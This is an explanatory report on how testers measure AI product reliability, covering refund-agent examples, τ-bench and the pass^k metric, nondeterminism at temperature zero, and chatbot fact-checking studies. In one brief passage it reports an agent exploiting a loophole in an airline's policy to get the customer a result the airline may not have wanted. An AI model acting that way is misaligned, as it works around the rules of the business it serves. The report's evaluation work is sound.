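# Measuring the reliability of AI products: task completion, consistency, groundedness and user trust

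## Four questions to ask of an AI product

The reliability of an AI product is how far people can depend on it to do what they ask. Most AI products now run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write and follow instructions. These products include customer-service chatbots, legal research tools and coding assistants. Testers study their reliability by giving them tasks and checking the output, and sometimes by watching what users do with it.

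Four questions cover most of what these tests measure. Does the product complete the task (task completion)? Does it do so every time (run-to-run consistency)? Do the sources it was supposed to use support its answers (groundedness)? Do people act on its output without checking it (reliance)? A product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### One refund request

A customer wants a refund for a kettle bought twelve days ago. The policy page allows refunds within 30 days, and the shop's website has a support assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that works through several steps and uses tools. It has one tool for finding orders and another for issuing payments. It also uses retrieval, which means that software searches a collection of documents, here the shop's policy pages, and passes what it finds to the model before or while the model answers.

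Task completion means bringing about the outcome the user asked for, within the shop's rules. A refund on day 45 would please the customer but break the 30-day rule, so it would count as a failure. Suppose the assistant finds the right page and quotes the rule correctly, but on every attempt the payment tool rejects the order number and the conversation ends without a refund. The customer checks their bank account the next day and finds no refund. The answer was grounded and the user checked the outcome, but the task was not completed. The behaviour was also perfectly consistent, because consistency means only that repeated runs on the same input give the same result, even if the product fails every time.

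A failure of consistency is harder to isolate. An assistant that issues the refund in 75% of attempts may look respectable on average. But *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calculates that the chance of three attempts all succeeding is then 0.75³, or about 42%. This is still partly a failure of completion, because some attempts issue no refund. In a purer case, the assistant always refunds the customer, but sends the money to the card on some runs and by a ten-day bank transfer on others. The policy allows both, so every run completes the task, but nobody can tell the customer in advance how the refund will arrive.

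Suppose the refund arrives every time, by the same route, but the assistant's reply mentions a 60-day window that appears nowhere in the shop's documents. The customer notices the discrepancy on the policy page but already has the money. A test that checked only the payment would pass this assistant, yet a later customer who reads the same reply and waits until day 45 could miss the real deadline.

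Reliance concerns people rather than software, and it is harder to separate from the other questions. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, so it can happen only when the product makes a mistake. A customer who never checks the assistant's confirmations comes to no harm until one of them is wrong. If the assistant gets everything right, users can fail only by trusting it too little, as when a customer doubts a correct confirmation and phones the shop, and a member of staff does the work again.

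A product can also fail in several ways at once. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two flights, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

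The reply was ungrounded because the page it linked to contradicted it, and the customer, Moffatt, acted on it without checking. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline had not explained why customers should need to check one part of the site against another, and found Moffatt's reliance on the reply reasonable. So a user who does not check a reply is not necessarily careless, since the product often gives them no reason to.

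### Turning the request into a test

Anthropic sketches a test for almost exactly this situation, in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One part checks the shop's records after the conversation to see whether the support ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A third assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on what the policy search returned.

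Ordinary code can check the records. The conversation calls for judgement, so that part goes to a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The two are checked separately because what an agent writes may not match what it does. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends the conversation by announcing a booking, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Model judges can grade free text that no fixed rule could score, but they may grade the same text differently on different occasions, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

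A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which testers use to compare products or track one product over time. Testers can run each task several times to measure consistency as well as completion and groundedness. The refund test cannot measure the fourth dimension, user trust, because it is an automated test that developers run without real users. Finding out what people do with an answer requires a study with human participants.

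### Grounded is not the same as true

An output is grounded if the documents that the product received, retrieved or cited support its claims. A claim is factually accurate if it is true, whatever those documents contain. If the shop cut its refund window to 14 days last month and nobody replaced the old page, an assistant that reports the page's figure of 30 days is grounded but wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes the same failure with more at stake. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it, although no individual component seems to have failed.

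Conversely, an answer can be correct even though its citations do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Distinguishing the two problems matters because they need different fixes. If the policy page is out of date, the shop has to fix the page, because a better model will still repeat the error.

Researchers do not always distinguish factuality from groundedness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the ways models make things up, describes factuality metrics as checks against the real world, but includes among them a method that compares claims with the documents a retrieval system supplied. Under the definitions used here, that method measures groundedness, and the outdated 30-day answer would pass it.

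Scoring groundedness means comparing the output with a source, so it makes sense only where the task depends on sources. A tester can check the assistant's statement about the refund window against a page, but has no source for checking its apology for the inconvenience, a poem or a list of names for a new product. Scoring those for groundedness would mean either failing every line or testing general knowledge instead.

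Even where the measure applies, a high score can make a product look better than it is. An assistant that replies only that refunds are subject to the shop's policy makes no unsupported claims but doesn't help the customer. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) introduced a benchmark with a complete list of the relevant facts for each case, so that omissions could be counted as well as unsupported claims. Among the leading models, the one with the most faithful output covered only 46% of the relevant facts, and the ranking of the models changed once coverage was counted. Completion and groundedness therefore need to be read together, because a product can easily raise its groundedness score by saying less and completing less of the task.

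### Trust is not the same as reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can depend on the product, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and point out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. The kettle customer could easily be in that position at midnight, when nobody is answering the shop's phone.

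In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students interviewed about their choices between human experts and AI systems said they relied heavily on AI even though they were openly sceptical of it. They cited made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is. Questionnaires about trust also have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But intending to rely on a system is not the same as relying on it, and the review recommends keeping the measures separate.

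Counting how often people follow an AI's advice also does not show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts every reply from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time without judging any of the replies. Experimenters therefore need to know whether each piece of advice was correct, so that they can count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of this kind in their review. After applying this and their other criteria to 729 search results, they kept 22 papers.

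### Three meanings of "reliability"

In everyday speech a reliable product is one that people can depend on, and all four questions bear on that.

Engineers use the word "reliability" more strictly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", a definition taken from an international standard. NIST defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true value. Pan and colleagues consider a claim of reliability meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise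 assesses reliability by consistency, robustness, predictability and safety rather than by average success.

Two AI products with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Consider two refund assistants that both succeed 80% of the time. One fails only on orders in a foreign currency, which make up a fifth of all orders. The other fails on one order in five at random. The shop can send foreign-currency orders to its staff, but it has no comparable way to guard against the second assistant's failures.

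In psychological testing, reliability is a property of the measuring instrument, meaning that its scores are consistent and precise. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that a test must be reliable to be valid, but can be reliable without being valid. A model judge that fails a conversation on Monday and passes the same one on Tuesday is unreliable in this sense. If a judge always rewards a polite tone, it is reliable but may be measuring the wrong thing.

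This last meaning is easy to confuse with the product's consistency, because testers check both by repeating a test. If the refund test gives seven passes out of ten today and nine tomorrow, either the assistant or the judge may have varied. Pan and colleagues warn that the ranking of agents can also shift with the choice of tasks and judge.

In what follows, "reliability" on its own has the everyday meaning. The engineering and measurement senses appear only with a label.

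### Other ways to divide the subject

These four questions are a practical choice, not a standard. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and fairness, and counts "valid and reliable" as one of them. It says the full list rarely applies in any one setting. The four questions suit products that do a job for a user, often from documents, but they omit much that a buyer might care about, including cost and speed.

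Evaluations with other purposes use different criteria. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These criteria suit a concern with public information, but they don't cover whether a chatbot completed a task such as issuing a refund.

Microsoft's guidance for product designers, *Define good output quality*, is closer to the scheme used here, but it puts the questions in order. A reviewer first checks whether the available information supports the output, and considers its usefulness only if it does. In its example, meeting notes record that a team discussed delaying a launch but reached no decision. A summary that lists the delay as a decision and names Alex as its owner fails the first check, however clear and decisive it sounds. Where no source exists,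 reviewers check the output against what is known, which this report calls checking factual accuracy.

The order makes sense for text that people act on, because a well-organised summary of a decision that nobody made is more dangerous than a muddled one. It works less well when the product itself takes the action. The assistant that paid the right refund but misquoted the refund window would fail at the first step, and the reviewer would never record that the customer had the money. Separate scores would record both the correct refund and the misquoted window.

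Microsoft's *Decide what to evaluate first* takes users into account by advising teams to start with outputs that people rely on without checking the source. It also advises using pass-or-fail checks on which two reviewers would agree, and suggests putting off issues that are not stable across prompts and contexts. Putting these off is reasonable for a team writing its first tests, since intermittent faults are hard to score. Taken literally, though, the advice would delay work on a refund error that occurs one time in ten, which a shop with thousands of customers would see every day.

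## τ-bench: can a customer service agent succeed every time?

If an agent gets a refund wrong one time in ten, a test that runs the task once has a 90% chance of missing the error. Testers can catch such errors by running each task many times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer service agents, around this idea. They also proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Their employer Sierra, which builds such agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. The first version had 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

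### One task, step by step

In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, played by a language model (GPT-4 in the original tests) following a written instruction hidden from the agent. According to the instruction, Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

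The agent has the shop's policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. One rule in the policy decides the case: the shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. A successful attempt runs like this:

1. Mei asks for both things. The agent finds her account by name and postcode, because the policy requires an identity check first.
2. It looks up the order, sees that it has arrived, and searches the catalogue for the cheapest pet bed and office chair.
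3. It tells Mei that she can have only one of the two. The return would give her back $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64.
4. Mei picks the return. The agent lists the details and waits for an explicit yes.
5. It calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card, and the order's status changes to "return requested".

After the customer model ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with a target state, which a human annotator defined by writing down the correct changes. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The attempt passes only if both checks succeed.

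This works only if each task has a single right outcome. If the instruction didn't specify what Mei does when she can't have both, the customer model might choose differently on different runs, and a faultless agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions after reading trial conversations. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never completed.

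### What a database check catches and misses

A grader who reads only the conversation has to take the agent's word for what happened. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading that can be, using a similar benchmark of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. They examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In about 81% of these attempts, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly and had called at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also showed no error. Their signs of completion were deliberately simple, so a careful reader of the full transcripts would have caught some of these failures. But the database comparison catches them with little effort, along with changes that nobody asked for, which turned up in 43% of the failures.

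The comparison is a stricter test of results than a check of the conversation, but a looser test of method, since the agent can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order.

It also misses some failures. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that issued Mei's return without asking her to confirm would break the policy and still pass, because the database would end up the same. The assistant that paid for the kettle but misquoted the refund window would probably pass too, since the program searches the messages only for required information. And when the agent should refuse a request, it can match the target database by doing nothing, because the target is an unchanged database.

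The opposite error also occurs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, though the airline might not have wanted that result.

Some failures come from the simulated customer or its instructions. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. In a separate sample of airline failures, the customer model caused only 2% to 4%. A larger worry is that simulated customers are too much alike. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave them different personalities and found that the pass rate on the same task could be 50% with one personality and 100% with another. This result comes from only 19 simulated conversations, so it shows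 that personality can affect the pass rate but gives little indication of how large the effect usually is.

The customer model also phrases its messages differently on each run, so repeated attempts at a τ-bench task don't have identical input. The pass^k metric therefore measures whether the agent handles changes in a customer's wording as well as its own randomness. For a product that real people will talk to, this is probably more useful than testing with identical input each time.

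### Two measures from the same attempts

Suppose a tester runs one task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Now pick k of those n attempts at random. There are C(n,k) ways to do so, where C(n,k), read "n choose k", counts the sets of k items that one can draw from n. Of these sets, C(c,k) contain only successes. The estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is therefore

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

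An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The only way to miss is to draw k failures, and there are n − c failures to draw from, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the ordinary success rate.

An agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 attempts has a pass^1 of 80%. There are 210 sets of four attempts, of which 70 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. There are 45 sets of eight attempts, and only one avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 2.2%. Yet pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of these attempts include at least six successes.

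The 2.2% looks wrong beside a simpler calculation. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. But that calculation assumes that the tester knows the agent's true success rate, and all the tester has is ten attempts. An agent with a true rate of 80% will sometimes succeed nine times in ten and sometimes seven, and the estimate of pass^8 swings wildly between these cases:

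| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 16.8%, so the formula is right on average, or unbiased. But for a single task it is typically off by about 30 percentage points, because k is so close to n. Any two sets of eight drawn from the same ten attempts share at least six of them, so the 45 sets provide far less information than 45 independent sets would. More attempts per task would reduce the error, and so does averaging over tasks. Across 115 tasks of this kind, the error from run-to-run luck falls to about 3 percentage points.

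Li and colleagues use a different formula, (c/n)^k, which gives 16.8% for 8 successes in 10. That happens to be the right answer here, but over many repeats of the ten-attempt experiment the formula would average about 29%, because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky runs lower it. They accept this bias because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes weak models on hard tasks. Anyone comparing pass^k figures from two papers should check which formula each used.

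### Two agents that both average 80%

Two agents can tie on a leaderboard that shows only average success rates and still differ in consistency. If one agent always solves the same 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 80%, because repetition changes nothing. If the other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass^8 is 16.8% and its pass@8 is almost 100%.

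Two models can have similar average scores but differ in how consistently they succeed. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% while Kimi-K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, averaged 57.4%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Sorting the tasks this way shows a sharp difference between the two models. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks every time, 129 some of the time and 147 never. Kimi-K3 solved only 68 every time, but it failed on every run for just 31.

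Most agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the chance of success varies with some shared condition, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. For example, Sierra's *tau-bench* code page lists a GPT-4o agent with a pass^1 of 60.4% in the shop and a pass^4 of 38.3%. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 13%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

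The two imaginary agents differ in pass^8, but both would fail one customer in five if each customer brought one request and the requests resembled the test tasks.

The first agent has the same advantage as the assistant that failed only on foreign-currency refunds, because the shop can have its staff handle the fifth of requests that the agent fails. This works only if the shop can recognise those requests when they arrive. Otherwise, the agent will fail those customers however often they try.

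With the second agent, two attempts would be enough for 96% of customers. But a second attempt helps only if the customer notices the first failure and the agent hasn't already done damage, which it often has in τ-bench's shop. One simulated customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", and GPT-4o exchanged only the first. The shop allows one exchange per order, so a retry could not have exchanged the second. The first agent looks safer when a task involves changes that can't be undone, but the second is probably better for looking up a tracking number.

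Pass^k alone doesn't separate steadiness from ability, since an agent can score low by solving few tasks or by solving many of them unreliably. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides pass^3 by pass^1. The first imaginary agent would score 1 on this ratio and the second 0.64. On τ²-bench tasks translated into five languages used in Southeast Asia, the model that solved the fewest tasks had the highest ratio, 0.63, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the other two. These differences are too small to rank the models, but they show that a weaker agent can be about as steady as a stronger one on the tasks it can do. The ratio means little without the success rate, because an agent that solved only one task in a hundred, but solved it every time, would score 1.

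### Scores since 2024

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues first compared, but it completed only 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues sorted 36 of GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks by cause. In just over half, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or missing information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action under the policy, as with the split exchange. In the rest, it did only part of the job, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

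τ-bench also reports how GPT-4o did without the policy document. Its score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of its success in the shop therefore seems to have come from common sense rather than the written rules, so a shop with unusual rules could expect worse results.

Scores then rose quickly. Within a year of the release, Sierra reported that the best models were scoring above 80% pass^1 in retail. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom support, where the agent has to talk customers through steps on their own devices. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 74% in retail and 56% in airline but only 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass^1 in telecom as in airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k rose, a difference that can't be seen from the averages alone.

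By 2026 these three domains had become fairly easy. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* announcement, which introduced a much harder banking version, leading models routinely exceed 80% pass^1 in all three. The *tau-bench* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a Sierra run from February 2026 in which the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B scored 84.4% in retail, 81.5% in airline and 97.8% in telecom.

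Some of the rise may be due to changes in the tasks rather than better agents. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release corrected tasks in all three domains. Scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not results on the same test, but the rise in airline, from 35% to over 80%, is probably too large for corrections alone to explain.

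A high average score does not show whether an agent is consistent. The τ³-Bench release reports an average of about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. That average is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 27%, if an agent is equally likely to fail every task, to 85%, if it fails the same tasks every time. On the harder tasks that Li and colleagues set, the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

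### When pass^k is the wrong measure

Pass@k became popular for testing models that write code, where it often makes sense. If a programmer has a good set of automated tests, a model can write ten versions of a function and the programmer can use the tests to find one that works. The nine bad versions waste only a little computing time, but pass^k would lower the system's score for them even though they never reach users. Anthropic similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that people expect to work every time.

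Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks testers use pass@k far too freely, because it makes almost anything look good with enough attempts. Brooker's example in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) is rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, which has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks when the results can be checked reliably and no person is waiting for them.

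Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if no one could tell which one did. A product therefore needs a reliable way to pick out a successful attempt, or it will fall short of its pass@k score. This is difficult in customer service, since many of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues studied looked finished. The product also has to choose an attempt before the agent changes any real records, because otherwise a shop could issue a separate refund for each attempt.

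One problem with pass^k is that someone has to choose k. A customer who returns one kettle cares about pass^1. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day at an 80% success rate should expect about 200 failures, whatever its pass^8. A larger k makes sense for someone who repeatedly relies on the same operation, such as a clerk who processes the same kind of claim every morning and stops checking the results after the first week.

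A team's choice of measure can also determine which version of an agent it releases. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) used τ²-bench to test a method for improving agents through their own experience. In airline and retail, the method raised pass^3 and lowered pass@3. In telecom, pass@3 rose to 62.5%, while pass^3 fell to zero.

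## Why the same question can get different answers

The simulated customers in τ-bench word their requests differently on each run, so some of the inconsistency that pass^k measures comes from changes in the input. But a chatbot can also give different answers to identical wording. The cause can be the arithmetic behind the model or something outside the model, such as a web page that changed overnight. These causes need different fixes, so testers have to find out which one is responsible.

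### One prompt, 1,000 replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

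Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, contained 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

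All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 gave the place as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Such a split affects everything that follows, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. The 992 replies must have split again later, since the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts.

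### How other people's requests affect the reply

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

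A token's score depends on many long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can shift it slightly. Usually this makes no difference, because one token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one scores highest.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the chip for changing the order of addition between runs, because it does many calculations at once and was thought to add up the results in whatever order they finish. Some operations do depend on which calculation finishes first, but according to the lab's post, a model doesn't normally use them when it writes a reply.

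The main cause turned out to be the number of other users. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch grows when the server is busy. With a large batch, each of the chip's processing units, or cores, can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a sum among several of them and combines the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. A reply about Feynman can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though none of their text enters the reply.

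### A fix, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which batch size affected the order of addition, so that the order stays the same however busy the server is. One is attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. To process 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four blocks of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number when the load changes. The rewritten version uses a fixed block size, such as 256, so the tokens always form three full blocks and a last one with the remaining 232. With the new operations, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical.

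The fix slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on a single chip, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company had put little effort into speed, so later versions could narrow the gap. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one attempt to build on this work in SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

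Preventing server load from affecting replies mainly helps testers. If they change one thing and the reply changes, they know that server load was not the reason. Identical replies can still all be wrong, and a small change in the wording of a question can still change the answer.

### Different words or a different answer?

The 80 different texts gave two versions of Feynman's birthplace, and both are true because Queens is part of New York City. A test that compared the replies word for word would still rate the model as very inconsistent. The most common text made up only 7.8% of the replies, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

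Comparing answers by their wording can also hide a serious difference. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers about voting in the United States, found two responses in which the model Muse Spark gave the date of the midterm elections as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. A measure of shared words would rate an answer with the wrong date as almost identical to a correct one, but a voter who relied on it would arrive a day late.

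Graders therefore need to compare claims. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used a model to split each answer into separate claims and check each one against a list of facts from a reference answer. To compare two runs, a grader can adapt this method by checking whether each claim in either answer follows from the other answer. If the answers contradict each other, they differ in substance. If a claim appears in only one answer, the grader has to decide whether its absence from the other matters.

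Differences between answers matter in practice when they would change what a person does. An extra sentence about Feynman's hobbies wouldn't, but a missing deadline would, even if the rest of the answer was true. ISD counted such omissions separately and found that 16% of the responses in its study were accurate but left out something useful to a voter, such as a key deadline or the options for proving identity.

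The grader can also cause variation. In a comparison by Majithia and colleagues, their model usually split a text into two or three more claims than human annotators did. Anyone who uses a model judge to measure consistency should first have it grade the same answer several times, to see how much of the variation comes from the judge.

### Five chatbots over ten weeks

The Feynman experiment used one model, one prompt and one setting. Full Fact came closer to everyday use by asking five leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a news report from Turkey's public broadcaster, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

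For Full Fact's first report, published in October 2026, staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using benchmark answers they had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is asked in different ways, so the wording of answers can change.

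The results were mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer.

Chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current or missed changes to policies or figures. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ISD found outdated information in its American study too, most often from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

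Consistency and timeliness can conflict. Suppose the government raises a benefit in week five of a ten-week test. A chatbot that gives the old figure every day is consistent, but it is wrong for about half of the test. A good chatbot would change its answer in week five, and a grader who only looked for changes would mark it down. Testers therefore need a reference answer for each date to tell whether a changed answer is a correction or an error.

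The study used only 22 questions, some chosen because they were contentious, so it can't show how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong. Its strength is that it ran long enough that it can capture what happens when a policy changes or a company replaces its model, which a thousand runs in one afternoon would miss.

### What changes in a live product

Consumer chatbots usually combine a model with other features. They may search the web, remember earlier conversations and follow instructions that the user never sees. The search results, memories and instructions can all change from one day to the next, adding to the variation caused by random draws and server load. Laboratory testers can usually hold these three things fixed by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), the channel that developers use to reach a model directly.

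| What can change | How it could affect the answer | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company puts a new model behind the same product name | Request a specific version through the API |
| Search results | An outdated page moves to the top of the results | Save the pages and supply the same ones on every run |
| Hidden instructions | The company tells the model to keep its answers shorter | Write a fixed set of instructions for the test |
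| User history | The chatbot remembers that the user lives in Scotland | Use a new account, or send no earlier messages |

Text that a user never sees can noticeably affect a model's answers. Majithia and colleagues put questions about British government services to 11 models, once with basic instructions and once with three sample exchanges added to show what a good answer looked like. Kimi-K2's average score rose from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.84 to 0.80. A company that adds examples to its hidden instructions could therefore make its product better or worse without changing the model.

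### Finding the cause

Suppose a chatbot says on Sunday that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, and on Monday, correctly, that it isn't. The chatbot may have been unreliable on both days rather than updated overnight. If it had a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer each time, someone who asked once a day would see the answer change from one day to the next 42% of the time, even without an update.

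A tester should therefore begin by asking the question many times within a few minutes, from new accounts. If about 30 of 100 answers are wrong on Sunday and again on Monday, there is no overnight change to explain. If 30 are wrong on Sunday and none on Monday, something probably changed, and the tester can look for it one step at a time:

1. Keep Monday's model and instructions, but supply the web pages that the chatbot found on Sunday. If the errors come back, the search results were responsible.
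2. If they don't, go back to Monday's pages and switch to Sunday's version of the model.
3. If the answers are still right, restore Monday's model and try Sunday's instructions.
4. To check the effect of user history, compare a new account with one that has had earlier conversations about benefits in England.

Each step needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. A tester needs about 60 runs of each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% error rate and a 10% one. Rare variations take many more runs to detect. A tester who sent the Feynman prompt ten times would have had a 92% chance of never seeing "New York City" as the birthplace.

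Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that only work in combination. For example, an outdated page might cause errors with the old model but not the new one, so restoring only Sunday's pages or only Sunday's model would not bring the errors back. If no single change brings them back, the tester has to try the changes in pairs.

Outsiders often can't carry out these steps, because companies don't reveal everything that goes into a consumer app. In an earlier test of how chatbots handle false claims, Full Fact said it could not tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps or online. It tested through an API, and OpenAI and Google objected. A Google spokesperson said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel most people don't use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them.

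The objection is fair, since an API test may leave out the app's search tools and instructions. But Google's retest doesn't show which difference mattered. It used a different channel from the original trial, apparently with newer models, and took place after Full Fact had contacted the company. Running the old and new models through both channels on the same day would have separated the effects of the model and the channel.

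### Variation across questions

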